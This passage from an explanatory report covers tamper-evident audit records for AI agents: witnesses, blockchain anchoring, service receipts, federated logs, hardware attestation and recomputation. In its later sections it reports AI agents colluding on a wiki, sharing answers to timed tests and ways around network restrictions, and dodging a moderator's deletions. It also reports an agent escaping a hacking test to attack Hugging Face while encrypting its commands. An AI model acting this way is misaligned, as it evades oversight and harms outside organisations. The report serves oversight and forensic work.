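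A wider network is forming around shared lists of logs at witness-network.org, but much of it is for testing. As of April 2026, Google offered development and staging witnesses and was still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* also lists one testing and one staging witness, both due to run until December 2029, and a production witness with no launch date. The company tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second, and limits normal use to 100 requests a second. At that rate it could sign one checkpoint a minute for each of 6,000 agent logs, so capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle for firms that want witnesses for their agents. Finding enough independent production witnesses is harder.

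### What makes witnesses independent, and who pays them?

The threshold rule's assumption that each witness must be corrupted separately fails when witnesses share an owner. Rudberg acknowledges that Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis have the same parent company, and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. If the parent could direct all three, requiring signatures from all three would provide no more protection than requiring one.

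Witnesses with different owners can still be compromised together if they run the same software. A malicious update could compromise all 15 ArmoredWitness devices at once, although the public firmware log should make such an update easier to discover. transparency.dev treats the network as a single "reputational unit" backed by TrustFabric, and wants more organisations to run their own networks.

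Where a witness runs also matters. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness that runs in the same process as the company's staging logs and on the same machine as its production logs. This is a reasonable way to test software, but someone who took over the machine could control both the log and its witness, so a reader of those logs would need other witnesses.

Sharing a jurisdiction can have a similar effect to sharing an owner, because one court may be able to give orders to several separate organisations. The custodians of ArmoredWitness devices are meant to reduce the risk that anyone coerces a single team. However, the policies described so far don't set a minimum number of countries, so a reader who fears government pressure would have to add that requirement.

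A practical policy can require a minimum number of witness signatures and also require signatures from witnesses run by particular parties. *Think Global, Act Local* suggests that Google's browser might require at least one signature from a witness that Google runs. Similarly, the firm's client could run a witness and require its signature on every checkpoint. If the insurer also required the signature of the client's witness, the firm couldn't show the client and the insurer conflicting histories without the client's help.

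How to fund witnesses is less settled than the cryptography. IPng Networks describes its witnesses as a courtesy and runs them on a best-effort basis. Google invites log operators who want a service agreement to discuss terms. Free witnesses may disappear or be offline when a firm needs them. If the operator pays the witness, the witness has a reason to keep the operator happy, as accountants do when clients pay for their own audits. Letting readers choose which witnesses to accept reduces this conflict somewhat, because an operator gains nothing by hiring a lenient witness that its readers don't accept.

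### A small recorder that needs an outside witness

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source Python package that Brian Kuan built for AI agents. The package, about 5,300 lines long, runs inside an agent and records its tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. Each action becomes one line in a hash-chained file, with hashes and redacted summaries in place of the raw values. Anyone with the file can check the chain without an account or a key.

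An operator could still delete all of Tuesday's records and recompute the rest of the chain. A party outside the operator's control can expose this by periodically storing the number of records and the latest hash. If it stored these values on Tuesday night, a customer who later receives the shortened file can recompute the hash at that record number and find that it doesn't match the stored one.

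A witness can reveal that records are missing only if someone removed them after the witness stored a hash, although Help Net Security presents the witness as the solution to missing records.

The halo-record witness is also simpler than the witnesses in the networks above. Its two numbers fix a point in the chain, but a customer needs the file to check what came before that point. A single witness could sign two different histories without anyone else contradicting it. One witness may be enough for a customer who trusts it, but a witness run by the vendor would give the customer no assurance.

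Kuan plans to fund the project through a hosted witness service. He says the users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out, so there is little evidence yet of how well the service would work in a dispute. He also mentions that Hugging Face, the AI platform that an autonomous agent attacked in July 2026, could retrieve only some of that agent's logs. A witness could not have restored the missing logs, because it keeps only a hash of the records.

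### Anchoring on a public blockchain

An operator can instead publish the log's hashes on a public blockchain, a ledger kept by many computers so that no single party can easily rewrite it. *Agent Flight Recorder* does this and keeps the log's contents off the blockchain. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved it, what was executed and what changed, along with the sources, the code and any other agent involved.

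The recorder links the events in a hash chain and groups them into batches, called epochs. It builds a Merkle tree over each epoch and combines the tree's root, M, with the result for the previous epoch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

It then publishes the 32-byte value Rₜ with a pointer to the previous one. A reader who has an event and its inclusion proof recomputes Rₜ, compares it with the published value and checks that the pointers form an unbroken sequence.

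Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the processing cost of 100 publications on a test network and projected prices for 100,000 events. They assumed one event a second and compared Ethereum's main network with a cheaper "layer 2" network that settles its transactions on the main network.

| Events per epoch | Time between publications | Main network | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
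| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Fees and currency prices change, so the ratios are more reliable than the dollar amounts. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. For an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply, neither delay matters much.

The recorder also detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork that the researchers planted in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone had missed edits and deletions of the last event, which has no successor to expose the change. These results confirm that the software works as designed, but most of them were predictable from the cryptography. The researchers compared blockchain anchoring with transparency logs only in theory, and ran no test against witnesses.

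Their main argument for a blockchain is that parties can use it without agreeing on a neutral intermediary. This advantage is limited because a reader must know which blockchain account belongs to the operator, and the researchers have the operator publish this separately. If the operator could give its client one account and its insurer another, it could anchor a different history in each.

An honest witness checks the consistency proof and refuses to sign a rewritten log. The blockchain contract stores the value it receives, so a reader must discover any conflict with another value later. However, values published on the blockchain remain available to everyone, while *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* requires a witness to keep only the latest checkpoint for each log. Someone who expects a dispute about March should therefore save a cosigned checkpoint from March.

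Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves suggest that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain where two organisations have agreed on an auditor in advance. The firm and its client can do this by naming the witnesses and the threshold in their contract. A blockchain makes more sense when an agent deals with strangers and nobody can say beforehand who will need to check its log.

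### Entries between checkpoints

Neither method protects an entry until a checkpoint covers it. The agent's log records tx-19 at 10:02:14. If the next checkpoint is due at 10:05, the operator has nearly three minutes to alter or delete the entry, even though the email has already reached the recipient. Witnesses will then cosign the altered log without detecting the change.

More frequent checkpoints shorten the unprotected period but can't remove it. An operator can also deliberately delay a checkpoint or blame a failed connection. *Agent Flight Recorder* lets the agent continue when the blockchain is unavailable, so the unprotected period grows until the connection returns. Someone outside the firm has to watch for checkpoints that arrive later than an agreed limit.

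For a few consequential actions, the firm could require the log entry to be cosigned before the action takes place. The agent would log the proposed email, the operator would collect the required cosignatures, and the mail gateway would then release the message. The gateway would have to verify the inclusion proof and the cosignatures itself, since the agent's report that it had them could be false. This would delay each email and stop delivery whenever too few witnesses were online, so it suits confidential attachments better than routine correspondence. It works only for messages that pass through the gateway.

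## How can several organisations' records be joined into one account?

Witnesses can protect only what an operator logs. If the operator never records an agent's request, the best evidence may come from the organisation that received it, which doesn't run the agent and often has little reason to hide what the agent did. A receipt is a record of an agent's request, signed by the service that received it. Each receipt covers only one service, so an auditor who wants an account of a whole task has to collect records from several organisations and match them.

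### How a service issues a receipt

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which each service an agent calls sends the agent's owner an encrypted receipt through a public log. Figuera compares it to Apple's Find My network, where passing iPhones report the position of a tag that has no internet connection, and only the tag's owner can decrypt the reports.

The service first needs the owner's public encryption key. It usually can't look up who owns an agent, and it can't safely ask the agent, because a compromised agent could supply an attacker's key. Sello puts the owner's key inside the authorisation token, the signed permission that the agent presents when it calls a service. The token issuer's signature covers the key, so swapping the key invalidates the signature.

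Suppose the firm's agent uploads a document to a law firm's online portal.

1. The agent sends the portal its request and its token, and the portal verifies the issuer's signature.
2. The portal carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The portal writes a receipt with the kind of action, the time, the outcome (success, error or denied), and hashes of the request and the response.
4. The portal encrypts the receipt with the owner's key from the token.
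5. It adds a readable header, which identifies the portal's signing key, the log and the hash of the token, and signs the whole package.
6. It submits the package to a transparency log that the token lists, where independent witnesses cosign the checkpoints.
7. The log returns an inclusion proof.

To retrieve the receipts, the owner hashes the token and searches each log for entries with that hash. For each receipt, the owner checks that the header names the log that supplied it, verifies the inclusion proof, looks up the portal's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents. The owner discards any receipt that fails a check. Because the receipt holds only hashes, the owner also needs a copy of the original request to confirm which document the agent uploaded.

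Ordinary email doesn't fit this scheme well. Delivery between mail servers involves no token from the agent's owner, so the recipient's server couldn't determine whose key to use. A hosted email service that the agent calls to send its messages could issue receipts, but the firm chooses and pays that service.

### Whom the receipts protect

Figuera assumes an attacker who controls the agent, the operator's servers, the network path and all of the operator's monitoring. The attacker can also read the public log and submit anything to it, but doesn't have the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key. Figuera also assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest. Under these assumptions, the attacker can rewrite every trace on the operator's machines but can't forge a service's receipt or alter a logged one undetected.

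The protection also depends on whoever issues the tokens and whoever runs the registry of service keys. An operator who controlled the issuer could put its own encryption key in the token, leaving the owner with receipts that only the operator could read. An operator who controlled the registry could list a fake service and sign receipts in its name. Figuera describes the registry, a signed file that owners download, as a stopgap.

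Sello suits an owner who distrusts the operator. It is less useful to a client who distrusts the owner, because only the owner can decrypt the receipts and could withhold embarrassing ones. Figuera has sketched, but not built, a version that would also let a regulator decrypt each receipt.

Creating and verifying receipts takes little computing time. On an Apple M2 laptop, the software took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one, and each receipt took up 467 bytes. At the measured batch speed, an owner could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times exclude any network delay. The Sello instructions reproduced by pkgstats include an option that spares the agent this delay, in which the service answers first and submits the receipt in the background. However, the service may lose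 the receipt if it crashes before submitting it.

### Why receipts may be missing

An agent that acts only through services outside the scheme leaves no receipts, so its owner finds the same empty log as if the agent had done nothing.

A service can also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. Figuera suggests looking for corroboration, since a real action involving several services should have left a receipt from each. This makes lying harder but not impossible, and it doesn't help when the action involved only one service.

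Even genuine receipts may not reach the owner. If the log holds twenty matching receipts and its operator returns only ten, all ten pass every check, and their inclusion proofs don't show whether others were withheld. The omission may be unintentional, because Rekor, the public log that Sello's first version uses, can search only certain fields, and the token's hash may not be among them. An owner who needs a complete set could download the whole log and search it, which takes substantial resources but avoids relying on the operator to return every match. Services could also submit each receipt to several logs, or the log's operator could sign a statement that its answer was complete up to a given entry. Sello's first version does not guarantee completeness by any of these methods.

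The largest obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. The service would do the work while the owner got the benefit, and a receipt might be used against the service in a dispute. Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026. PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists version 0.1.13 of a Sello package, but that isn't evidence that any service uses it. Figuera hopes that regulators will require receipts, that payment systems will settle only with services that issue them, or that customers will pay more for them.

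Companies that sell agents have a clearer motive to keep checkable records. Brian Kuan, who wrote the halo-record package, told Help Net Security that vendors adopt it "because it closes deals". Customers ask these vendors what the agent did with their data. The law firm's portal has no customers who ask this about the firm's agent.

### Gateways

A gateway works without the services' cooperation. It records every request that passes through it, including those to services that issue no receipts, and it can block requests. However, the operator usually runs the gateway.

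| Who writes the record | What the writer can record | What the writer can miss | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Instructions, model replies, tool calls | Whatever the software omits | Operator |
| Gateway | All requests routed through it | Other routes, and what the service did next | Operator |
| Receiving service | Requests to that service and their outcome | Everything the agent did elsewhere | Another organisation |

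*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies a signed record of each decision to let an agent use a tool. The record identifies who decided, which tool the agent wanted, how the policy applied and when. Anyone can verify it without contacting the issuer. According to Figuera, Farley's reference software runs as a proxy between the agent and its tools and signs for whoever operates the proxy. An operator could therefore produce a valid signature on a false decision.

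Figuera compares Sello with seven such systems and finds that none combines Sello's four main features, which are signing by the receiver, encryption to the owner, a public log and retrieval by the owner. His claim that none of the seven has the receiver sign is less convincing, because by his own account one of them, Signet, has let the receiving server sign with its own key since version 0.4.

A firm can use a gateway to record actions across services and check the gateway's log against receipts from individual services. If a portal has issued a receipt for an upload that the log omits, an auditor has reason to doubt the gateway's entries for other services too.

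### Linking the records

A federated log is a set of logs that different organisations keep under shared identifiers and rules, with no party controlling all of them. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a design for one. The user's software records requests and approvals, the agent records its decisions and delegations, and each service records the request as it arrived, "not as reported by the Agent".

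The participants attach a shared context to their records. It includes a trace ID for the whole task, a parent ID that points to the event that led to the recorded one, and a delegation chain that lists everyone who passed on authority, starting with the user. The context can travel inside the authorisation token or in the headers of a web request. If every participant copies the identifiers faithfully, no central system has to work out which records belong together.

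The draft has separate record types for conversations, actions, delegations and permission changes. Its sample records, which all have the same trace ID, also illustrate what an auditor would look for. In one, agent-42 creates a calendar event at 10:00 under a permission to write to the calendar, but in another, the user approves that permission only at 10:02. In a third, agent-42 authorises a second agent to send email, although the permission in agent-42's own sample token covers only the calendar. Kuehlewind and Birkholz offer these samples to illustrate formats and probably did not mean them as one run. In a real log, an auditor would have to ask whether the agent acted before it had permission and delegated a power it lacked, or whether earlier permission records were missing.

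An organisation may use hardware attestation, independent transparency logs, both or neither, depending on how strong its evidence needs to be. Without an outside copy, each organisation can rewrite its own share of the record. The draft also doesn't solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened, or of operators in every role colluding.

The design is at an early stage. The September 2026 revision, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, remains an individual submission without IETF endorsement. The designers' request for an IETF session on forming a working group was declined on 6 July, according to the document history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026).

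### One task across three organisations

Suppose an employee asks the firm's agent to have a contract translated and delivered to an outside lawyer. The firm's agent passes the job to a translation company's agent, which uploads the translation to the law firm's portal. All three organisations use the same trace ID. The entries below are invented and identify the files by shortened hashes.

| Entry | Kept by | Time | Event | Parent |
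|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Firm | 14:00:05 | Employee requests translation and delivery | none |
| F2 | Firm | 14:00:20 | Agent permits one upload to the law firm before 15:00 | F1 |
| F3 | Firm | 14:00:21 | Agent sends contract 8c2f to the translator | F2 |
| T1 | Translator | 14:00:23 | Translator's agent receives 8c2f | F3 |
| T2 | Translator | 14:06:40 | Translator's agent uploads translation d41a | T1 |
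| L1 | Law firm | 14:06:38 | Portal receives d41a from the translator's agent | T2 |

The auditor matches the records in both directions. For each entry recording something sent, the auditor looks for its arrival, pairing F3 with T1 and T2 with L1. This reveals claimed actions that no recipient recorded. The auditor also looks for the sender's entry for each arrival, as accountants do to test completeness, which reveals actions that the sender left out. The auditor then compares the matched upload with the permission in F2, which allowed one upload to one place before 15:00.

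A mismatch rarely has only one explanation.

| What the auditor finds | What it could mean |
|---|---|
| T2 but no L1 | The upload failed, the portal lost or withheld its entry, or T2 is false |
| L1 but no T2 | The translator's log omitted the upload, someone else used the account, or L1 is false |
| Both entries, different hashes | The portal converted the file before hashing it, someone altered the file on the way, or one entry is false |
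| Two arrivals, one upload entry | The software retried, the agent made a second upload without logging it, or the portal repeated an old entry |
| An arrival with no link to F2 | Some system dropped the identifiers, the upload belonged to another job, or the agent had no permission |

A retry normally sends the same file, so a second arrival with a different hash points to a second upload. Figuera's rule for owners treats receipts as duplicates of one event if they have the same signing key, token, action type and hashes, and the same time to the nearest second. This rule would merge two real uploads of the same file in the same second, and would count a retry as a separate action if it fell in the next second.

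If every entry matches, the auditor has good evidence that d41a reached the law firm with permission, unless the organisations colluded. But the auditor can't rule out that the contract also went elsewhere, because the three logs would still match if the translator's agent had also sent it to a fourth company outside the scheme.

### Clock differences

In the table, the portal receives the translation two seconds before the translator's agent uploads it, most likely because their clocks differ. If one organisation's clock can be wrong by up to *a* seconds and the other's by up to *b* seconds, their timestamps establish which event came first only if they differ by more than *a* + *b* seconds. If each clock may be two seconds out, for example, the timestamps must be more than four seconds apart. Here the parent ID shows the order without relying on clocks, because L1 refers to T2 and so must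 have come after it.

Clock errors can change an audit's verdict. The firm's policy requires approval before delivery, and the logs for tx-19 put the approval four seconds before. If the authorisation server's clock had been five seconds slow, the approval would really have come a second after delivery. An auditor needs to know either how accurate the two clocks were or that the gateway does not release an email until it has received the approval.

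Someone who steals a service's signing key can put any time in a receipt. Sello's rule for cancelled keys therefore relies on when the log added the receipt, and the owner rejects any receipt added at or after the cancellation. A thief can't get around this by backdating a forgery, though forgeries logged before the cancellation still pass. The owner can also end up rejecting a genuine receipt if the service issued it just before cancelling the key and submitted it just after.

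### Missing identifiers and shared accounts

Many services identify their callers by browser cookies, fixed passwords for software (API keys) or session codes of their own design, which may have no place for a delegation chain. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the IETF draft by email, asked how the chain should continue through such a service. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, proposes adapting existing identity standards to agents, but this would help only with services that adopt those standards.

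Without a shared identifier, the auditor has to match records by the file's hash, the recipient and the approximate time. This works for a document sent once, but not for a standard form sent fifty times a day. An agent could also start a new trace ID to hide an action. Backward matching would still find the arrival, but its origin would be unknown, so the auditor might not connect it with the right task.

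When a person and several agents share one account, a service's records can show what the account did but may not show who used it. Sello derives an agent's identifier from its token, so two agents with the same token look like one. Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend giving each agent its own short-lived credential, tied to a key that the agent generates and keeps. They also recommend labelling each agent to distinguish it from software operated by a person. The firm could then tell the agent's uploads from the employee's, if neither can use the other's credential.

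### A public wiki's edit history

In 2026, outsiders reconstructed AI agents' activity from a website that was not built to record it. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found that agents had used an old German-language wiki as a message board. According to their site, collusion.wiki, they found about 18,000 posts across several websites, most of them on the wiki.

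The wiki kept old versions of its pages, so when a moderator deleted the agents' pages, the investigators rebuilt most of them. Some deleted pages are permanently lost because the wiki saved only edits of more than 64 characters. The wiki also published the IP address behind each edit.

The edits showed agents exchanging answers to timed research questions and sharing ways around their network restrictions. One agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup whose name began with ZZZ. A log that kept only the final state of each page would have lost much of this.

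The evidence of who ran the agents is indirect. Mint reports that about half of them chose names that suggested a link to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. Of about 17,000 edits on the wiki that the investigators attribute to agents, 98.5% came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. The investigators also found that OpenAI's web-fetching tool usually requested the same pages within minutes of an edit. Together these clues make a strong case, though a signed identifier for each agent would have made attribution simpler. OpenAI told Reuters before publication that it couldn't respond to findings it hadn't been allowed to review.

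The wiki held only what the agents wrote there, not their private reasoning or their instructions. The investigators also couldn't tell whether the agents were in training or being tested. The operator would have to supply the missing records.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July intrusion

In July 2026, an AI agent got out of its test environment during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. The agent took over a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, on another company's infrastructure and used it to attack Hugging Face. Evidence of the attack was therefore spread across at least three organisations.

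Kuan, promoting his own logging package, said the agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days and that Hugging Face found it impractical to reconstruct them by hand. Hugging Face's own account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, largely supports him. The account's summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, gives about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". The company's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), gives the exact total as 17,613.

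The figure is therefore a minimum for the attack and may be well below the true number. The recovered actions run from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, Universal Time, which is about four and a half days. A passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026) puts the time inside Hugging Face's own systems at roughly two and a half days and describes reconstruction by hand as "impractical".

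Kuan was also right that the logs were only partly recovered. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved "some of the agent logs" from the outside sandbox. Its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), had referred on 16 July to the "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events, so the later account is more cautious.

Much of the reconstruction thus rests on logs from the agent's side. Hugging Face compared them with records from its own servers, which makes them stronger evidence than an agent's log alone. The summary doesn't include the number of the 17,600 actions that appear in both sets, so a reader can't tell how much of the timeline has independent support. The agent had also encrypted its commands. Hugging Face used an AI model to decode most of them, so some remain unread and the timeline depends partly on the model's accuracy.

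The details recorded for each action also mattered. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent marked every destructive command to the cloud system as a dry run, which simulates the command without carrying it out. A log that listed the commands without this marking would have shown deletions that never took place.

Hugging Face couldn't identify the operator from its records, and on 16 July it still didn't know which AI model was behind the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have some stolen credentials cancelled. It learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and only then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. The credentials linked the two investigations as a trace ID would, but only a week after the last recovered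 action.

The victim's records also didn't give a reliable count of the agents. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent", whereas collusion.wiki's timeline puts the number involved at about 700. The operator's side had gaps too. METR (2026), which investigated at OpenAI, reports that its data didn't capture some attack-related activity.

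## Can hardware or re-running the work show which system acted?

Matched logs can tie an upload to the firm's account, but they don't show which program or AI model was using the account. The firm might tell its client that the agent runs an approved model inside a harness that logs every tool call, and then run something else. To check, the client can ask for a processor's signed statement of the software it loaded, or have someone repeat the model's computation and compare the result with the record.

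### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer. The processor encrypts its memory and shuts out everything else, including the machine's main operating system and its administrators. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software is inside. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe the process for a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a physical one) on AMD processors:

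1. Before the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the first program it will run. This hash is the program's measurement.
2. As each further component loads, such as the firmware and the operating system, the virtual machine measures it too and compares the result with a reference value. If they differ, the start-up halts.
3. The verifier, in this case the client, sends a random number.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the first program's measurement, the random number and the hash of a public key created inside the virtual machine. The random number prevents the operator from presenting an old report.
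5. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares all the measurements with approved values.
6. The client uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection, so that only the machine that produced the report can read the client's requests.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and need their own attestation. In this design, the main processor's report includes a hash of the GPU's report.

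To decide which values to approve, the client or a reviewer it trusts must also inspect the harness's source code and work out the measurement it should produce.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

If the attestation report passes verification, the client knows which code the processor loaded. Attestation would expose a copy of aider that someone had altered before loading, but not the replies missing from SWE-agent's records, because the unmodified SWE-agent software would match its approved measurement.

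Software can also change after it loads. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running harness can change its behavior without changing the launch measurement. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component that passes the check will keep behaving as measured, and they do not defend against a later takeover. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, attestation at launch is well established, but continuous attestation of running software "remains largely undefined". MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, includes rules for how often to repeat the check and how to treat a reboot.

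The attestation report also doesn't show whether every action passed through the attested software. The firm could run a second, unmeasured copy of the agent on another machine and give it the same email password. To block messages from that copy, the mail gateway could accept the agent's messages only if they are signed with a key that exists solely inside the protected machine.

### An agent platform inside protected hardware

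Bodea and colleagues' system, Omega, applies a similar restriction to the agent itself. It runs many agents in one protected virtual machine because starting a separate virtual machine for each agent takes about 18 seconds. The agents run at the lowest of three privilege levels and have no network access. To use a tool, an agent must go through a more privileged program, the orchestrator, which checks the request against the user's policy, forwards or blocks it, and logs the decision. When a task ends, the user receives the result, the relevant part of the log, and a report covering the model, the agent's code, the policy, the input and the result.

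In this design, an agent can't reach anything outside the system without being logged, as long as the orchestrator's code is sound and the privilege levels keep the agent from accessing it. The prototype didn't separate the privilege levels, and the researchers tested it without the measured start-up, so the tests can't confirm that either part works. From another measurement, they estimate that separating the levels would slow tasks by at most 0.03%.

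The added running time looks modest. When agents worked on simulated websites, each step took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation. These figures exclude the time spent measuring components. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while the input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Omega can reuse most of these results, so a firm that keeps one agent running all day would rarely need to repeat the slower attestations.

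Bodea and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in the agents' inputs. Between 90% and 100% of the attacks in each of five categories succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded when a policy was in place, although the defense against one category relied on asking the user to confirm the action. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies that blocked them, so the result is limited evidence about attacks that a policy's author hasn't foreseen.

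### TRACE, a common format for the evidence

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification for putting such evidence into one signed record. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it was taking on TRACE from OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing. OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The documentation for version 0.1 gives a sample record and lists the standards TRACE draws on.

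| Part of the record | What it holds | Existing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | The signed container for all the fields | EAT (RFC 9711) |
| Subject | The agent's identity | SPIFFE |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights (the numbers that make up the model) | SPDX or CycloneDX |
| Runtime | Type of processor and the measurement | RATS |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, and whether the software enforced them | none listed |
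| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | none listed |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the tool calls, and how many there were | MCP and A2A |
| Build provenance | How and where someone built the software | SLSA |
| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict on the attestation | EAR |
| Transparency | Link to an entry in an append-only public log | SCITT |

A TRACE record for the task that included tx-19 wouldn't contain the email's recipient, because it holds only a hash and a count of the tool calls. An auditor would need the transcript itself, which may have gaps like any other self-written log. If another company hosts the model, the hash of the model's weights is only as reliable as that company's own attestation, because the firm's processor never loads the weights and can't measure them.

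A valid TRACE record proves only what the attested software recorded. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, therefore overstated its reach when he told Infosecurity Magazine that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". OPAQUE cited an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test as a reason for the standard. A TRACE record from that test could have covered the calls made through the attested software, but not what happened afterwards on another company's machines.

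Neither the Linux Foundation's announcement nor the documentation reports a test by anyone outside the project. Version 0.1 is a developer preview, and later changes may break existing software. The Linux Foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but that number can include automated installations and doesn't measure use. Which organization will host the technical work is also unsettled. The announcement assigned it to the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine corrected its article after learning that the Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

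### Checking the work by repeating it

Recomputation doesn't require the client to trust the operator's processor. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a version of it for rival states that have agreed to limit AI development and trust neither each other nor each other's chips. The text is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which invites specialists to find its mistakes. Its method works as follows:

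1. Small devices called network taps copy all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. They hash it in batches without interpreting it.
2. The taps send only the hashes to the verifier. The servers' owner keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The owner feeds the matching traffic into a sealed-off group of computers inside its own data centre. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the owner has failed the check.
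5. At least three sets of machines, which the owner, the verifier and a third party trust respectively, repeat the model's computation from the same inputs and compare the output with the recorded one.
6. If the machines agree, they release a minimal verdict. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The order matters because an owner who knew the sample in advance could prepare honest records for only those items. The sample can be small because its required size depends on the rate of false records the verifier wants to detect, not on the volume of traffic.

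The re-run can use fast AI chips that nobody trusts. A small trusted device gives the chip the inputs but not the output that the owner claimed, then compares the two outputs itself. Without the claimed output, a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

For the firm's agent, re-running the work could confirm that the approved model, given the recorded instructions and documents, produced the tool call for tx-19. Proof of delivery would still have to come from the gateway or the recipient. Unlike a self-written log, the taps capture traffic whether or not the harness logs it. Any traffic not explained by the declared work would be a reason to investigate. This holds only if nothing bypasses the taps, so Cankaya's design also needs guards, inspections and defences against signals sent by radio or through the power lines.

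### Why the same model may give a different answer

A re-run is easiest to judge when its output matches the original exactly, but model outputs often don't match. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds up to 1.01.

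A GPU adds millions of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (how many requests it processes together). A different order can change the rounding and so slightly change the result. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ from the original run.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured the effect in models that turn text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size shifted values by up to about 0.0000001 at standard precision and 0.0001 at half precision. With one method of reducing the arithmetic to 8 bits, the other requests in the batch could shift a value by 0.03. Repeated runs under the same conditions on an Apple M2 chip gave identical results, which suggests that the differences have causes an operator can record.

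*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that common software for running models gives repeatable results if the operator records the right details and avoids operations whose order is left to chance. To reproduce those results, the verifier needs the exact weights, the chip type, the software versions, the batch size and how the operator split the work between chips. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it can be logged as a single number. A software emulator also reproduced the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs without using those GPUs.

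An exact match would be strong evidence of which system acted, because the pattern of rounding errors depends on both the software and the hardware. Requiring one would also remove the margin of error that an approximate comparison allows, which a dishonest operator could use to hide messages or unreported work. But the emulator is a proof of concept that Cankaya hasn't optimised for speed.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, because it could result from the operator declaring the wrong model, a faulty chip, or a bug in the checking software. Cankaya wants the parties to test for common false alarms and agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch. Without such a procedure, a dishonest operator could blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

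### Replaying a recorded run

Developers also use "replay" to mean stepping through an agent's run again using stored responses. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packs an agent's run into a signed file and offers four ways to replay it. In the "mocked" mode, the software gives the agent the model's stored replies instead of calling the model. An investigator can then reconstruct an incident even if the provider has since changed or withdrawn the model.

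In ten tests of this mode, NovaFabric made no live calls to a model. Only 2 of 10 tool-using workloads finished, because NovaFabric doesn't yet substitute stored responses for live tool calls. If an agent sent an email during the original run, replaying the run could therefore send it again.

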